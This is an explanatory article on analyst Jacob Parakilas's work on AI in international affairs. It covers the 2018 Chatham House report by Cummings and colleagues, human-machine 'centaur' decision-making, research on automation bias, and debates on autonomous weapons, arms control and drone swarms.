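# Jacob Parakilas on artificial intelligence and international affairs

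## Who is Jacob Parakilas, and how did the Chatham House report come about?

Jacob Parakilas is a defence and US foreign policy analyst and a research leader at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND. Parakilas's writing on artificial intelligence (AI) begins with *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (2018), a joint report by Cummings, Roff and colleagues for the London policy institute Chatham House, and continues in a magazine column about defence technology and in research by RAND teams. Parakilas has a doctorate in international relations and came to AI through arms control and the study of American policy, not as a technologist. The work is worth reading alongside what engineers write because it is mostly about what governments and armed forces would do with a machine, and much less about how the machine works.

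### From student visas to defence research

Parakilas's first government job began in 2007 and concerned student visas, according to The Diplomat's *Jacob Parakilas* page. The job was at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and involved certifying American schools and universities so that their foreign students could get visas, according to *Jacob Parakilas*, a speaker's biography from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS. Before joining Chatham House, Parakilas also worked at the Arms Control Association and the World Security Institute, two Washington organisations concerned with weapons and security policy.

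Parakilas's academic work was mainly on violence outside regular wars. Parakilas took a master's degree in Middle East and Central Asian security at St Andrews, then a doctorate at the London School of Economics (LSE). The doctoral thesis, *The Mexican drug "war"* (Parakilas 2013), covers drug violence in Mexico between the presidential elections of 2006 and 2012. Its hypothesis was that the drugs trade can, under certain conditions, create a "market of violence", where people with no political aims have reasons to commit violence of a kind that criminals normally avoid. Parakilas concluded that Mexico broadly fitted this pattern, but saw some hope towards the end of the period that the incentives were changing. Parakilas also researched nuclear weapons, armed groups in the Middle East and the arms trade in Mexico.

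A post as head of weapons at Action on Armed Violence, a London charity that works to reduce armed violence, came next. Then, from 2014 to 2019, Parakilas was at Chatham House as deputy head of its US and the Americas Programme, with the job of explaining American foreign and domestic policy to people outside the United States. (An author page at the British magazine Prospect, Prospect's *Jacob Parakilas*, has the title "Assistant Project Director, US", so the deputy's post may not cover all five years.)

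Parakilas also worked on wargames at Chatham House. In a policy wargame, players take the parts of governments or other bodies and work through an invented crisis, while the organisers watch what they decide and why. According to ICDS, Parakilas was in charge of working out how the institute's new Simulation Centre would operate, and coordinated seven such games. A paper by Parakilas and Thomas Raines on one exercise, about transatlantic responses to far-right populism in Europe, came out in May 2018, a month before the AI report, according to European Sources Online's *Parakilas, Jacob* page. Chatham House ran similar exercises on cybersecurity. On Think Tanks described how people in these exercises played themselves or a fictional organisation while the organisers fed them specially made emails, news reports and social media accounts. This experience is relevant to Parakilas's writing on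 AI because wargames are a way to work out how other parties might act, and the 2018 report covers the use of AI to forecast other parties' moves.

After leaving Chatham House, Parakilas moved to Lagos, worked as a consultant and wrote a column for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asia-Pacific affairs. He was also an associate at LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank. The column ran twelve times between 22 January and 9 April 2021, about once a week. Only one of those twelve columns mentions AI in its title, and it is about the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Others covered climate change, special forces, the British navy's aircraft and the size of Canada's new frigates.

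Parakilas then returned to government, joining the political-military team at the US Embassy in London, which handled the US-UK defence relationship. Parakilas now leads RAND Europe's work on defence strategy and policy. The *Jacob Parakilas* page from the ONE Conference, a Dutch conference, lists research, advice and wargaming for the British, Ukrainian and allied governments. Parakilas also worked on a 2024 RAND Europe study of military AI.

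### An institute without opinions

Chatham House is the common name of the Royal Institute of International Affairs. It began in 1920 as a voluntary association and took its formal name when it received a royal charter in 1926. Its staff and associates publish research, hold events and brief governments, businesses and the press.

Chatham House's charter affects how the AI report should be cited. Under clause 6 of the *Charter and Bye-Laws* (2019), the institute "shall not express an opinion on any aspect of international affairs". The opinions it publishes belong to the people who sign them, as its *About us* page states explicitly. For example, when Parakilas and his colleague Hannah Bryce wrote in 2018 that moving towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons could be a useful strategy, they were giving their own view, which under the charter could not have been Chatham House policy.

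The clause is unrelated to the more famous Chatham House Rule, under which people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else attended.

### How the report came together

Parakilas's programme on the United States and the Americas produced the report with the institute's International Security Department, where Bryce had been assistant head. The department's staff worked on arms control, cybersecurity and drones, among other things. The basic funding came from the Chatham House Director's Research and Innovation Fund, and the acknowledgements list no outside sponsor for the project as a whole.

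Two of the authors did have sponsors for the research behind their chapters. M. L. Cummings, who wrote on warfare, thanked the US Army and Air Force, the Office of Naval Research, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Heather Roff, who wrote on the humanitarian uses of AI, thanked the Canadian government, the Future of Life Foundation and Google DeepMind, a leading AI company. These sponsors have an interest in the subject, but nothing in the acknowledgements suggests that they influenced the text. Under Chatham House's *Principles of independent research, convening and fundraising* (2013), the institute keeps control of its research whoever pays for it and sends its policy reports to outside reviewers. In their joint acknowledgements, Parakilas and Bryce thanked the "many peer reviewers" who had read all or parts of the report, but did not name them.

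Chatham House released the report in parts, beginning with the warfare chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), on 26 January 2017. The chapter on human security followed in May. Each author described the text as a draft for a report due in the autumn of 2017. Within about two weeks of the warfare chapter's release, Ivers (2017) summarised it for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *Who will have the AI edge?*, highlighting the argument that companies such as Google and Facebook could overtake armed forces in AI.

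The full report did not appear in autumn 2017 but on 14 June 2018, according to its landing page, Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018). The authors gave no reason for the delay, which left some parts more current than others. Parakilas and Bryce kept their introduction up to date until shortly before publication. It covers the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in March 2018 and a declaration on discrimination in machine learning from that May. Cummings's account of what AI could do was by then about seventeen months old, and it relied partly on older work. For the accuracy of image recognition, Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, used papers from 2012 and 2014. The field moves fast, so the age of this material matters in judging the chapter's forecasts.

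### Who wrote what

The title page lists five authors, with Parakilas fourth. Each chapter has its own byline, which shows fairly precisely who made which argument.

| Part of the report | Author | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction: AI and international politics | Parakilas and Bryce | 6 |
| The future of warfare | Cummings | 12 |
| Human security | Roff | 10 |
| Economic implications | Cukier | 14 |
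| Conclusions and recommendations | Bryce and Parakilas | 4 |

Parakilas therefore co-wrote ten of the forty-six pages and wrote none alone. Those pages are important because they include the introduction, which divides the uses of AI into analytical, predictive and operational roles, and the conclusions, which make recommendations to governments. The other three contributors made the detailed arguments about weapons, aid and jobs, including any that Parakilas and Bryce repeated with approval. The report opens with an unsigned executive summary.

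Cummings, an engineer, directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University and had been one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots. Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, specialised in the law, policy and ethics of new military technology, and later worked at DeepMind. Kenneth Cukier was a senior editor at The Economist, co-wrote the book *Big Data*, and sat on Chatham House's governing Council. Bryce had worked on explosive weapons, cybersecurity and the humanitarian sector, and co-edited the *Journal of Cyber Policy*.

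Cummings, the only engineer among the five contributors, wrote the chapter on weapons, which contains the report's only technical account of how an autonomous machine reaches a decision. Parakilas and Bryce, who came from weapons and security policy, wrote the framework around it and focused on the officials who would have to rely on such decisions.

### Scope and terms

The authors looked 10 to 15 years ahead from June 2018, to between 2028 and 2033, and even the earlier date has not yet arrived. They also said they were not attempting "specific predictions" for particular technologies. This makes the report harder to judge right or wrong than its subtitle, *Disruption Anticipated*, might suggest, though the authors did make some judgements about timing.

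The three fields they chose were military affairs, human security and the economy. Human security aims to protect people rather than the state, so it covers hunger and disease as well as violence. The report left out medicine, public health and law, although the authors thought AI might transform all of them within a decade or two. The exclusion was not strict, since the early version of the human security chapter, *Advancing Human Security through Artificial Intelligence* (Roff, 2017), described software that recognises cancers in images and mobile phones that could serve as cheap diagnostic tools.

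The other large omission was disinformation and election interference. According to the executive summary, the public turned its attention to AI's part in these only towards the end of the work, and the authors said they planned to cover the subject in a later project. Bryce and Parakilas did mention it in their conclusions, as a use of AI that was already easy to foresee.

Cummings defined AI broadly, as the ability of a computer system to do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or making decisions, and acknowledged that a household thermostat would arguably qualify. The report relies more on two narrower terms.

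Machine learning is AI whose behaviour is derived from data and not wholly written by programmers. Without machine learning, someone building a spam filter writes the rules for spotting spam. With it, the builder supplies many messages already marked as spam or not, and the program works out its own rules from them. Parakilas and Bryce complained in a footnote that people often use "machine learning" as a synonym for AI, when it is only one kind.

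Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system able to do any cognitive task a human can. Parakilas and Bryce expected it to take "decades, or perhaps centuries". According to the executive summary, AGI would need simultaneous advances in hardware, software and the understanding of what cognition is. Because they thought AGI so remote, they set it aside and wrote about systems that do limited tasks under human decision-makers who stay in charge. The report therefore offers little on what would happen if AGI arrived much sooner.

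The last distinction is between a drone and an autonomous weapon. Parakilas and Bryce use "military drone" to mean an aircraft that a person flies remotely. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. Two aircraft could look identical and still be classed differently, because the test is who or what picks the target. The report's use of "drone" is not entirely consistent. Cummings used the word for any unmanned aircraft, and so could write of an "autonomous drone", which would be a contradiction by the introduction's definition. There is also no settled measure of "meaningful" control. How much human control a weapon should be under was a central question for the government experts who met at the United Nations in April 2018, two months before the report came out.

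## How did the 2018 report expect AI to change international politics?

Parakilas and Bryce opened the report by Cummings and colleagues by arguing that politics may be among the hardest human activities to automate. They saw politics as the weighing of competing objectives, and thought people would resist handing that responsibility to machines even if the technology advanced much faster than expected. They therefore expected presidents and foreign ministers to stay in charge, but expected AI to change what they know when they make decisions and how fast they have to make them.

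Even this modest thesis implies that a leader can keep the formal power to decide but lose much of it in practice, if a machine selects the facts and there is little time to question them. Parakilas and Bryce did not go quite that far, but they warned that AI would bring new uncertainties into established ways of making decisions.

### Three roles for AI

Analytical systems make sense of data. The introduction's main example is a system that monitors sensors installed to verify compliance with a treaty on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This work requires a trained specialist but is tedious for a person, which makes it suitable for a machine. The system might raise many false alarms at first, but Parakilas and Bryce expected its accuracy to improve quickly as specialists reviewed and corrected those errors.

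This should work better for false alarms than for missed violations. A specialist who reviews the alarms will see the false ones, but a violation the system misses produces no alarm and so no correction. For an arms control treaty, the missed violation is probably the worse mistake. To catch it, someone would also have to check a sample of the periods without alarms, which brings back some of the dull work. The introduction does not cover this problem. The executive summary describes the likely impact of analytical systems as "attenuated rather than transformative".

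Predictive systems forecast events or other parties' moves. A government preparing for trade or arms talks might use machine learning to forecast the other side's positions and tactics. This is difficult because the other side also wants to win and, unlike most drivers around a self-driving car, may try to mislead the system. A negotiator who suspects that the opponent has a forecasting system can bluff or drop old habits, which makes records of past talks a poor guide. Parakilas and Bryce noted that the opponents might also be using predictive algorithms, which raises the risk of miscalculation.

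According to the executive summary, a power gap could open between states with such systems and states without them if the systems became accurate and trusted enough. Trust matters as much as accuracy because a government gains nothing from a correct forecast it does not believe.

Operational systems, which act in the physical world, include autonomous weapons, but the introduction gives as much attention to transport. Parakilas and Bryce thought that replacing truck drivers, ship crews and pilots with machines would barely change how the international system works day to day, but that the job losses could cause wide economic and political disruption. In a later chapter, Cukier counted 3.5 million truck drivers, 500,000 school bus drivers and 230,000 taxi drivers in the United States. He expected self-driving vehicles to arrive eventually, but thought industry forecasts of around 2020 were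 unrealistic.

Parakilas and Bryce wrote that AI would take on any of the three roles only if it could do the job at least as well as people, at a similar cost. Officials who already trusted their human analysts would have little reason to switch to an unproven system.

### Centaurs and the problem of checking

Parakilas and Bryce expected AI to enter government gradually through "centaurs", teams of a human and a machine in which the human keeps responsibility for the decision. The machine processes the data, and the human spot-checks the results, corrects them and fits them into the existing policy process. The US had already tried such teams for military use. In the conclusions, they also gave a political reason for this arrangement. Liberal democracy depends on accountability, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for an output that policymakers cannot trace back through the system.

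Parakilas and Bryce illustrate how this can go wrong with a crash in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S in self-driving mode drove at full speed into the side of a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Sunlight was reflecting off the trailer's white paint, and the car's sensors could not tell the trailer from the sky, so the car neither braked nor warned the driver. Investigators held the driver ultimately responsible for failing to oversee the system properly. Parakilas and Bryce found it hard to imagine a human making that mistake, just as no machine would drive drunk or tired. Because people and machines fail in different ways, each can in principle cover for the other. But each may also rely on the other to handle something that neither does, and responsibility can then "slip through the cracks".

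The 2018 report recommended dividing responsibility clearly and designing and testing the interface between human and machine extremely carefully. The crash suggests that a clear division does little by itself. The driver was supposed to watch for failures, and responsibility was clear enough for investigators to assign it to the driver. But the machine gave no sign that it was failing, and the driver did not stop the car.

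Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how well people do this kind of checking. They may accept a machine's output too readily (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the American public. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Military training may therefore make people less likely to follow wrong advice without helping them to use correct advice.

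Medical experts also both correct and introduce mistakes when they see AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of that line in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all assessments, but the total includes assessments where the advice was right, so wrong advice must have misled experts at a higher rate. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them more severe.

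The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence for it was much weaker where experts did work that matched their real jobs. This is good news for Parakilas and Bryce, whose human checkers would be specialists. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it is hard to help human judges who know that an AI system is right most of the time but not always, as would be the case with a good treaty-monitoring system.

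Most of this evidence is also about people following wrong advice, whereas the Tesla driver got no advice at all. Inspectors relying on a monitoring system would likewise get no warning of a violation it missed. The West Point experiment did not test for this kind of error, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites older research, in settings such as aviation, in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. So a centaur is probably a real safeguard when the human is an expert with enough time and an easy way to overrule the machine, but it is a much weaker one for a minister in a crisis.

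### Human security and the economy

Roff and Cukier wrote about people who do not make foreign policy but have to live with its results. In the report by Cummings and colleagues, Roff named three constraints on protecting them: governments and aid agencies cannot see threats coming, plan a suitable response, or give those involved the means to carry it out. She thought AI could help with each.

Roff's argument about seeing threats rests on a distinction between data and knowledge. Data are separate facts or readings, which become information only when someone analyses them and puts them in context. That information then builds knowledge. Machines are very good at finding patterns in data, and Roff's main example was EMBERS, a system that forecast important events in society from tweets, news articles, satellite images and even restaurant bookings. She reported that it forecast events up to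 eight days ahead with 94 per cent accuracy. That figure came from the project's own web page, and it is hard to know how useful the forecasts were without the rates of missed events and false alarms.

Roff wrote that the United Nations needs six to twelve months to plan and field a peacekeeping mission in a new crisis. She suggested that planning algorithms could automate most of the work of the UN department that supplies such missions. But she also attributed the delay to UN procedure, politics and a flat budget, which better scheduling would not change. Her suggestion that charities try the technology first seems more practical, since they face fewer rules and political obstacles.

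Roff's third point, about empowering people, came with the most warnings. An algorithm used in American sentencing had wrongly scored black defendants as more likely to reoffend. Aid agencies were taking refugees' fingerprints to prevent fraud, and a government could use the same records to persecute them. Roff wanted AI for human security to be open source, and she wanted data to be shared widely for purposes such as disaster relief but protected as strongly as possible. Sharing data and protecting it conflict in the refugee case. She proposed judging each application by whether it most benefits the least advantaged, a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, but this leaves open who would judge.

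Cukier expected AI to create a great deal of wealth but not to spread it more equally. He was sceptical of estimates of how much it would create. One forecast, which Facebook had paid for, was less than $3 trillion over ten years, while Bank of America Merrill Lynch expected AI and robotics to be worth as much as $33 trillion a year. The amount may remain unclear even in hindsight, because gross domestic product includes only what people pay for. If someone replaces a paid translator with a free translation program, measured output falls even though the service is as good or better.

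Cukier compared an Oxford estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were susceptible to automation with an OECD estimate of 9 per cent across 21 countries. The Oxford researchers looked at whole jobs, while the OECD looked at the tasks within them, and machines can often do only some of a job's tasks. Automation can even add jobs. In the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98 per cent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought far more of it. Cukier was less hopeful about wages. British workers saw no substantial gains in real pay until the 1840s, some 60 years after the industrial revolution began to disrupt their trades.

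Cukier is less consistent about poor countries. Many countries have grown richer by exporting cheap goods and then moving on to more skilled work. Robots could make those goods just as cheaply in rich countries, and Cukier warned that this might stall development and widen the gap between nations. But he also thought there was a good chance that AI would leave the economic balance between countries much as it was, provided they adopted it at a similar pace, as they had with mobile phones. This does not resolve the problem he warned about, because a country can adopt AI as quickly as it adopted phones and still lose its export factories.

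### The six recommendations

Bryce and Parakilas ended the report with six recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs* (Cummings and Roff, 2018), a short web version, gave the same six.

| Recommendation | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|
| Countries should develop their own AI expertise, so that it is not concentrated in the US and China | Partly: spending and graduates are countable, but there is no target |
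| Governments, companies and foundations should fund humanitarian AI on a not-for-profit basis | Yes, although the authors named no amount |
| People outside technical fields should understand what AI can and cannot do | Only roughly, through surveys |
| Public and private AI developers should work closely together, especially in defence | Yes: agreements leave a record |
| Policymakers and engineers should develop clear codes of practice | Partly: a code either exists or does not, but its clarity is a matter of opinion |
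| Developers and regulators should design human-machine interfaces carefully and review them constantly | Hardly, without a standard of care |

None of the six recommendations has a deadline or names a body to carry it out. The recommendation on defence partnerships is among the easiest to check, and such partnerships have since been formed. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe agreements in late 2024 through which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their models available for American defence and security work. But Bryce and Parakilas wanted partnerships to make critical systems safe and ethical through openness between institutions, and a signed agreement does not show that this has happened.

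### Data, prediction and AGI

Parakilas and Bryce wrote that predictive algorithms were "not yet necessarily more accurate" than people. Their evidence was a 2015 paper on automating data science, which is weak support for a claim about diplomacy. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Roff's statement in her chapter that EMBERS far outperformed traditional political science. Both could be right, since searching large amounts of public data for signs of trouble may be easier than working out what one negotiator will concede. Parakilas and Bryce also doubted that there would ever be one clear standard of success for prediction.

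Parakilas returned to the subject alone in October 2020 with *Imagination, Probability, and War*, a column in The Diplomat. It begins with the 1950s, when American and Soviet planners assumed that future wars would be nuclear and built nuclear torpedoes, landmines and even a bazooka. The nuclear battlefield never came, and precision-guided weapons eventually did the same jobs without the fallout. Parakilas took this as a warning against confusing a model with a prediction. A model trained on a great deal of data can still miss a change like the one that made the nuclear bazooka pointless.

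In the column, as in the 2018 report, machines sort data and humans decide, but Parakilas was now more worried about how well the two would work together. AI is good at recognising patterns, but imagining a different kind of war takes a different ability. A neural network might one day produce something like an original idea, but officials might not recognise it as one. Parakilas argued that if people and machines cannot make up for each other's limits, they create a new blind spot that an enemy can exploit. This is a stronger claim than the one about the Tesla, because an enemy can deliberately look for the blind spot.

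In April 2021 Parakilas questioned whether sorting data with AI would work at all. His article in The Diplomat, *Welcome to the Fog of More*, starts with a group of drones that hovered near US Navy destroyers off California in July 2019. Almost two years later, nobody seemed to know who had sent them. Parakilas argued that more data mostly means more complexity, and that waiting for AI to sort it out is not enough, since the amount of data keeps growing too. The greatest danger, he argued, is that officials may wrongly believe they understand and control the world better because they have more data about it. The general point is a good one and close to Roff's. The drones are a weaker example of it, because small, fast objects in the air are hard to identify, as Parakilas said, and the Navy may have had too little of the right data.

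The 2018 report forecast that AGI was decades or centuries away. To show how limited AI was at the time, Parakilas and Bryce wrote that a computer could sort thousands of pictures of cats and still fail to recognize a cat whose face was hidden. Language models can now pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a person in conversation. Erskine and Miller call this ability startling. Passing the test does not show that a system can do any cognitive task a human can, as AGI would, but after that kind of progress in less than a decade, "centuries" looks very hard to defend.

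Erskine and Miller call it "unfounded" to say that AGI has arrived or is about to, because, they argue, language models imitate deliberation and judgement without having either. That may be so, but if AGI means the ability to do the tasks, the test is what a system can do, and on that measure the 2018 report expected much slower progress than there has been.

### AI in decisions to go to war

The 2018 report's thesis was that AI would inform leaders but not decide for them, a distinction that matters most in the decision to start a war. Erskine and Miller see two ways for AI to enter that decision. In one, a system gives leaders predictions or recommendations, and humans still decide. This is the predictive role the 2018 report described. They cite reports of tests that used AI to anticipate military aggression, including work by Silicon Valley contractors with US special forces.

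Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will trust the output too much. People already tend to defer to computers, and they may defer more to a model that writes like a thoughtful adviser because they may suppose it has weighed the evidence or the ethics. Leaders could then hold the machine responsible instead of themselves. Parakilas and Bryce feared that it would accidentally become unclear whether a human or a machine was responsible, and Erskine and Miller add that a leader may welcome the chance to avoid responsibility.

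The other way is automated self-defence, which fits the 2018 thesis less well. Autonomous aircraft or submarines from two countries could meet and escalate without anyone intending it, or a system could respond automatically to a cyberattack and in effect start a war. No leader would make the decision at the time, although someone would have approved the system beforehand. Parakilas and Bryce saw part of this problem, noting that humans might react too slowly to weapons travelling at more than five times the speed of sound. But they treated it mainly as a question of military advantage and did not ask what it would mean for the decision to go to war.

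Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable". They point out that AI already contributes indirectly through intelligence work, that companies now offer models for military planning, and that states fear falling behind. They give good reasons to expect this role, but no example yet of a government going to war on a machine's advice.

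## What has Parakilas argued about autonomous weapons and military AI?

In their 2018 introduction to the report by Cummings and colleagues, Parakilas and Bryce wrote that autonomous weapons "do not in and of themselves necessarily change the balance of power". They gave the example of a strike aircraft. Without a pilot, it can stay in the air longer and losing it is less serious, but it is less flexible and versatile. They saw this as a trade-off and thought that a military with autonomous systems might be only slightly more capable than one without, at least in the near term.

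Parakilas and Bryce allowed for several exceptions. In space, in cyberspace and against hypersonic weapons, a machine's faster reactions might matter in the long run. Swarms of linked robotic vehicles that coordinate their actions might create entirely new military capabilities, though they thought it premature to call the technology ready. Cyberweapons that could learn and adapt might become far more effective than existing ones. They also expected autonomy to change how policymakers see and respond to threats more than it changed the fighting.

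With this many exceptions, the claim is fairly modest. It also compares single aircraft, whereas armed forces buy fleets. If an expendable aircraft costs a tenth as much as a piloted one, the same budget buys ten of them, and ten may well beat one. The flying costs in Cummings's chapter lend this some support. An hour's flying cost $68,362 for the F-22 fighter and $3,679 for the Predator drone, which could do most of the same core jobs apart from air-to-air combat. The Predator is remotely piloted, so the saving does not depend on autonomy.

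### Why Cummings thought the machines were not ready

Cummings's chapter contains the technical case for caution, which starts with the difference between automated and autonomous systems. An automated system follows if-then rules, so the same input always produces the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system estimates the best action from probabilities, so the same input can lead to different behaviour. Cummings wrote that most military drones in service were automated by this standard, even those that could take off, photograph a target and fly home without help.

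An autonomous system has to build a model of the world from its sensors, use that model to compare possible actions, act, and then update the model. Its performance depends on how accurate and current the model is. Drones could navigate autonomously before cars could because they need a simpler model. A map of routes, obstacles and no-fly zones is nearly enough for a drone, with radar to confirm which altitudes are clear, while a driverless car has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and estimate where each will be in a few seconds.

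Cummings ranked tasks by four levels of reasoning, adapted from a 1983 scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Her examples come mostly from flying. Keeping an aircraft level takes skill. The pilot repeatedly reads the gauges and corrects, and a computer can do the same with equations. If a fire light comes on, the pilot follows rules in a manual, which a computer can often do too. When no rule fits, the pilot needs knowledge. After an airliner lost both engines following take-off from New York in 2009, its captain had to imagine how each option would play out before choosing to land on the Hudson River. Expertise, the highest level, adds judgement and intuition under time pressure. Uncertainty increases with each level, and machines become less capable.

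Cummings's main military example compares two drone strikes. In the first, the drone attacks a fixed target on a military base. Someone has already chosen the target and knows where it is, so the drone mostly has to get there, and many countries already had missiles that could do this. In the second, the drone has to kill a particular person. It must find someone who moves, confirm the person's identity from live images, and judge that the weapon will kill nobody else. Cummings said a machine could not do this.

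The second strike is harder partly because the uncertainties compound. Suppose a machine can identify the person and detect whether bystanders are present, each with 95 per cent accuracy. If the two kinds of error are independent, it gets both right only about 90 per cent of the time.

Cummings argued that computers could not yet recognise targets reliably, citing an algorithm that identified objects with 15.8 per cent accuracy when choosing from about 22,000 categories. Other algorithms reached 60 to 70 per cent with 1,000 categories. These figures are a poor guide to image recognition now, but better recognition solves only part of the problem, since a camera cannot show who is standing behind a wall.

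However, Cummings described what a machine would need to kill the right person and no one else, and a government that cares less about bystanders can field a weapon that falls well short of that standard. A simple rule-following machine that attacks any vehicle in a given area would count as automated in Cummings's terms, but it would still select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Her chapter therefore gives good reasons to think that autonomous weapons able to spare bystanders were years away, but much weaker reasons to think the same of indiscriminate ones.

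### Engineers, money and commercial AI

Cummings also thought that armed forces were losing the people who might solve these problems. Between 2014 and 2016, the aerospace and defence industry worldwide spent only around 15 per cent as much on research and development as the information and communication industry. The car industry spent about three times as much as aerospace and defence. Engineers moved to the industries that were spending more. Google bought Boston Dynamics, once the leading American military robotics firm, in 2013, and Uber hired 40 roboticists from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015.

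Driverless cars were the clearest case. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the work in 2004, and when its programme ended in 2007 the cars could only drive slowly around closed courses. Companies then took the technology most of the way to market, while military ground vehicles made very little progress.

The spending comparison is rough because it covers all of each industry's research, most of which has nothing to do with autonomy. Money is also only part of the explanation. The US Navy developed the X-47 as an autonomous fighter-bomber and tested it successfully at sea, then decided to make it a refuelling tanker. Cummings attributed choices like this to a military culture in which drones can fill support roles but the prestigious jobs go to pilots.

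As a result, she thought, defence companies short of good engineers might field weapons without proper safeguards or testing, which she considered a more immediate problem than whether to ban autonomous weapons. She also thought governments might end up leasing critical AI services from companies such as Google, Amazon or Facebook. That forecast looks good, since the agreements of late 2024 that opened commercial models to American defence work are close to what she described. A military that rents its AI gets better technology than it could build, but depends on a supplier that mainly serves other customers.

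### Would a ban work?

Bryce and Parakilas concluded that moving towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "could be a useful strategy for policymakers at this time". Drawing on Cummings, they added that a ban would probably not stop the capability from developing, because private companies were doing much of the underlying research beyond the reach of state regulation. Cummings had also said that a ban would need careful drafting, since it is unclear whether "autonomous weapon" means the missile or the drone that carries it. The software used to guide a missile may also be very similar to the software used to deliver a parcel.

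The two positions are compatible if a ban is meant to control what armed forces do rather than what engineers know. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, allowing companies to make substances with peaceful uses but prohibiting them from being made into weapons. Péczeli (2024) similarly argues, about emerging technology in general, that states can use arms control to manage their competition without limiting development. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* recommends restrictions on how armed forces behave and use their weapons. For example, a rule that a person must approve every attack on people would not affect the parcel drone.

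Such a treaty could do some good even if some states broke it or stayed out. Bryce and Parakilas themselves thought a ban would deplete the market, and fewer buyers would presumably mean fewer cheap weapons for armed groups to acquire. A treaty would also give officers and engineers grounds to refuse. Compliance would be hard to verify, however, because a software change alone can make a remotely piloted aircraft autonomous.

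Bryce and Parakilas argued that "killer robots" were crowding out discussion of AI's many non-lethal uses, and that settling whether a robot may take a life would make room for it. This seems doubtful, because they admitted that the terms of a ban were contentious, and a long argument over them would keep killer robots in the news.

By December 2020, Parakilas was more pessimistic about the diplomacy. In a column that month, *Can Arms Control Make a 21st-Century Comeback?*, he blamed the poor prospects for arms control on an increasingly fractured international system and the lack of a meaningful hierarchy of threats. Without such a hierarchy, governments do not agree on which dangers to tackle first, so it is hard for them to trade concessions.

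In *How Do You Measure a Revolution in Military Affairs?* (The Diplomat, 2021), Parakilas described another difficulty, which is that arms negotiators can limit the wrong features of a weapon. After the First World War, five naval powers agreed to restrict the tonnage and guns of aircraft carriers but ignored the aircraft on board, which turned out to matter most. Carriers were so much more decisive than battleships in the Second World War that battleships all but vanished soon afterwards. Negotiators on autonomous weapons could easily make the same mistake, for example by limiting a drone's size or range when the important part is its software.

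The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which Parakilas and Bryce called welcome but "nascent" in 2018, have shown little sign of a breakthrough since. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few states that want the weapons can hold up an agreement. At the Shangri-La defence summit in Singapore in mid-2025, speakers repeatedly called for a return to arms control. Dobell (2025), in *Bring back arms control*, described this as an aspiration without a firm plan, and asked what there is to count now that the weapons are no longer just missiles and warheads.

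### Swarms, signals and disappointment

Parakilas took swarms more seriously in his columns than he and Bryce had in 2018. In *Swarms of Glory* (The Diplomat, November 2020), he called even the swarms possible with near-future technology a "leapfrog capability", which lets a poorer military skip a stage of development. Somewhat larger drones had already given smaller countries precise air strikes they could not otherwise have afforded. Because rich and poor countries would both want swarms, he thought the campaign to ban them before they spread faced an "enormously steep climb". He also asked whether there was any hope of keeping swarms from armed groups, since insurgents were already using commercial drones for reconnaissance, propaganda and attacks.

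He listed considerable technical obstacles. The robots must avoid hitting one another, share data, react to changes and resist jamming, and still be cheap and durable enough to compete with ordinary weapons. He noted that nobody had yet used a swarm in operations, but Israel did so within about a year. Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons* calls Israel's use of a swarm "just the beginning". It also describes an Indian test of 75 drones and a South African company's system of 41-kilogram drones that fly at over 100 miles per hour.

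Much of *Swarms of Glory* is about the uses of weapons outside combat. China had not fought a war since 1979, but it still used its military equipment to send messages to rivals and impress people at home. Other governments know how to interpret a warship near a disputed boundary. Parakilas doubted that they would interpret a thousand small armed drones over a military parade in the same way, and feared that someone might have to kill people with a swarm before others took it seriously. He also wondered whether national stories about brave soldiers could expand to include the programmer who refined a targeting algorithm.

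He developed the point about signals in the February 2021 column on military revolutions. DARPA had just paid companies to begin designing a drone that would launch from a large aircraft in flight and carry its own air-to-air missiles. If it worked, it might make fighter aircraft largely obsolete, but Parakilas asked how anyone would know. He argued that a weapon's strategic value depends partly on how well possible enemies understand what it can do. China's anti-ship missiles could count as a success without being fired if they kept American ships away from Taiwan. A country can also waste a powerful weapon, as the French did in the Franco-Prussian War when they used their volley guns, forerunners of the machine gun, like artillery and mostly missed.

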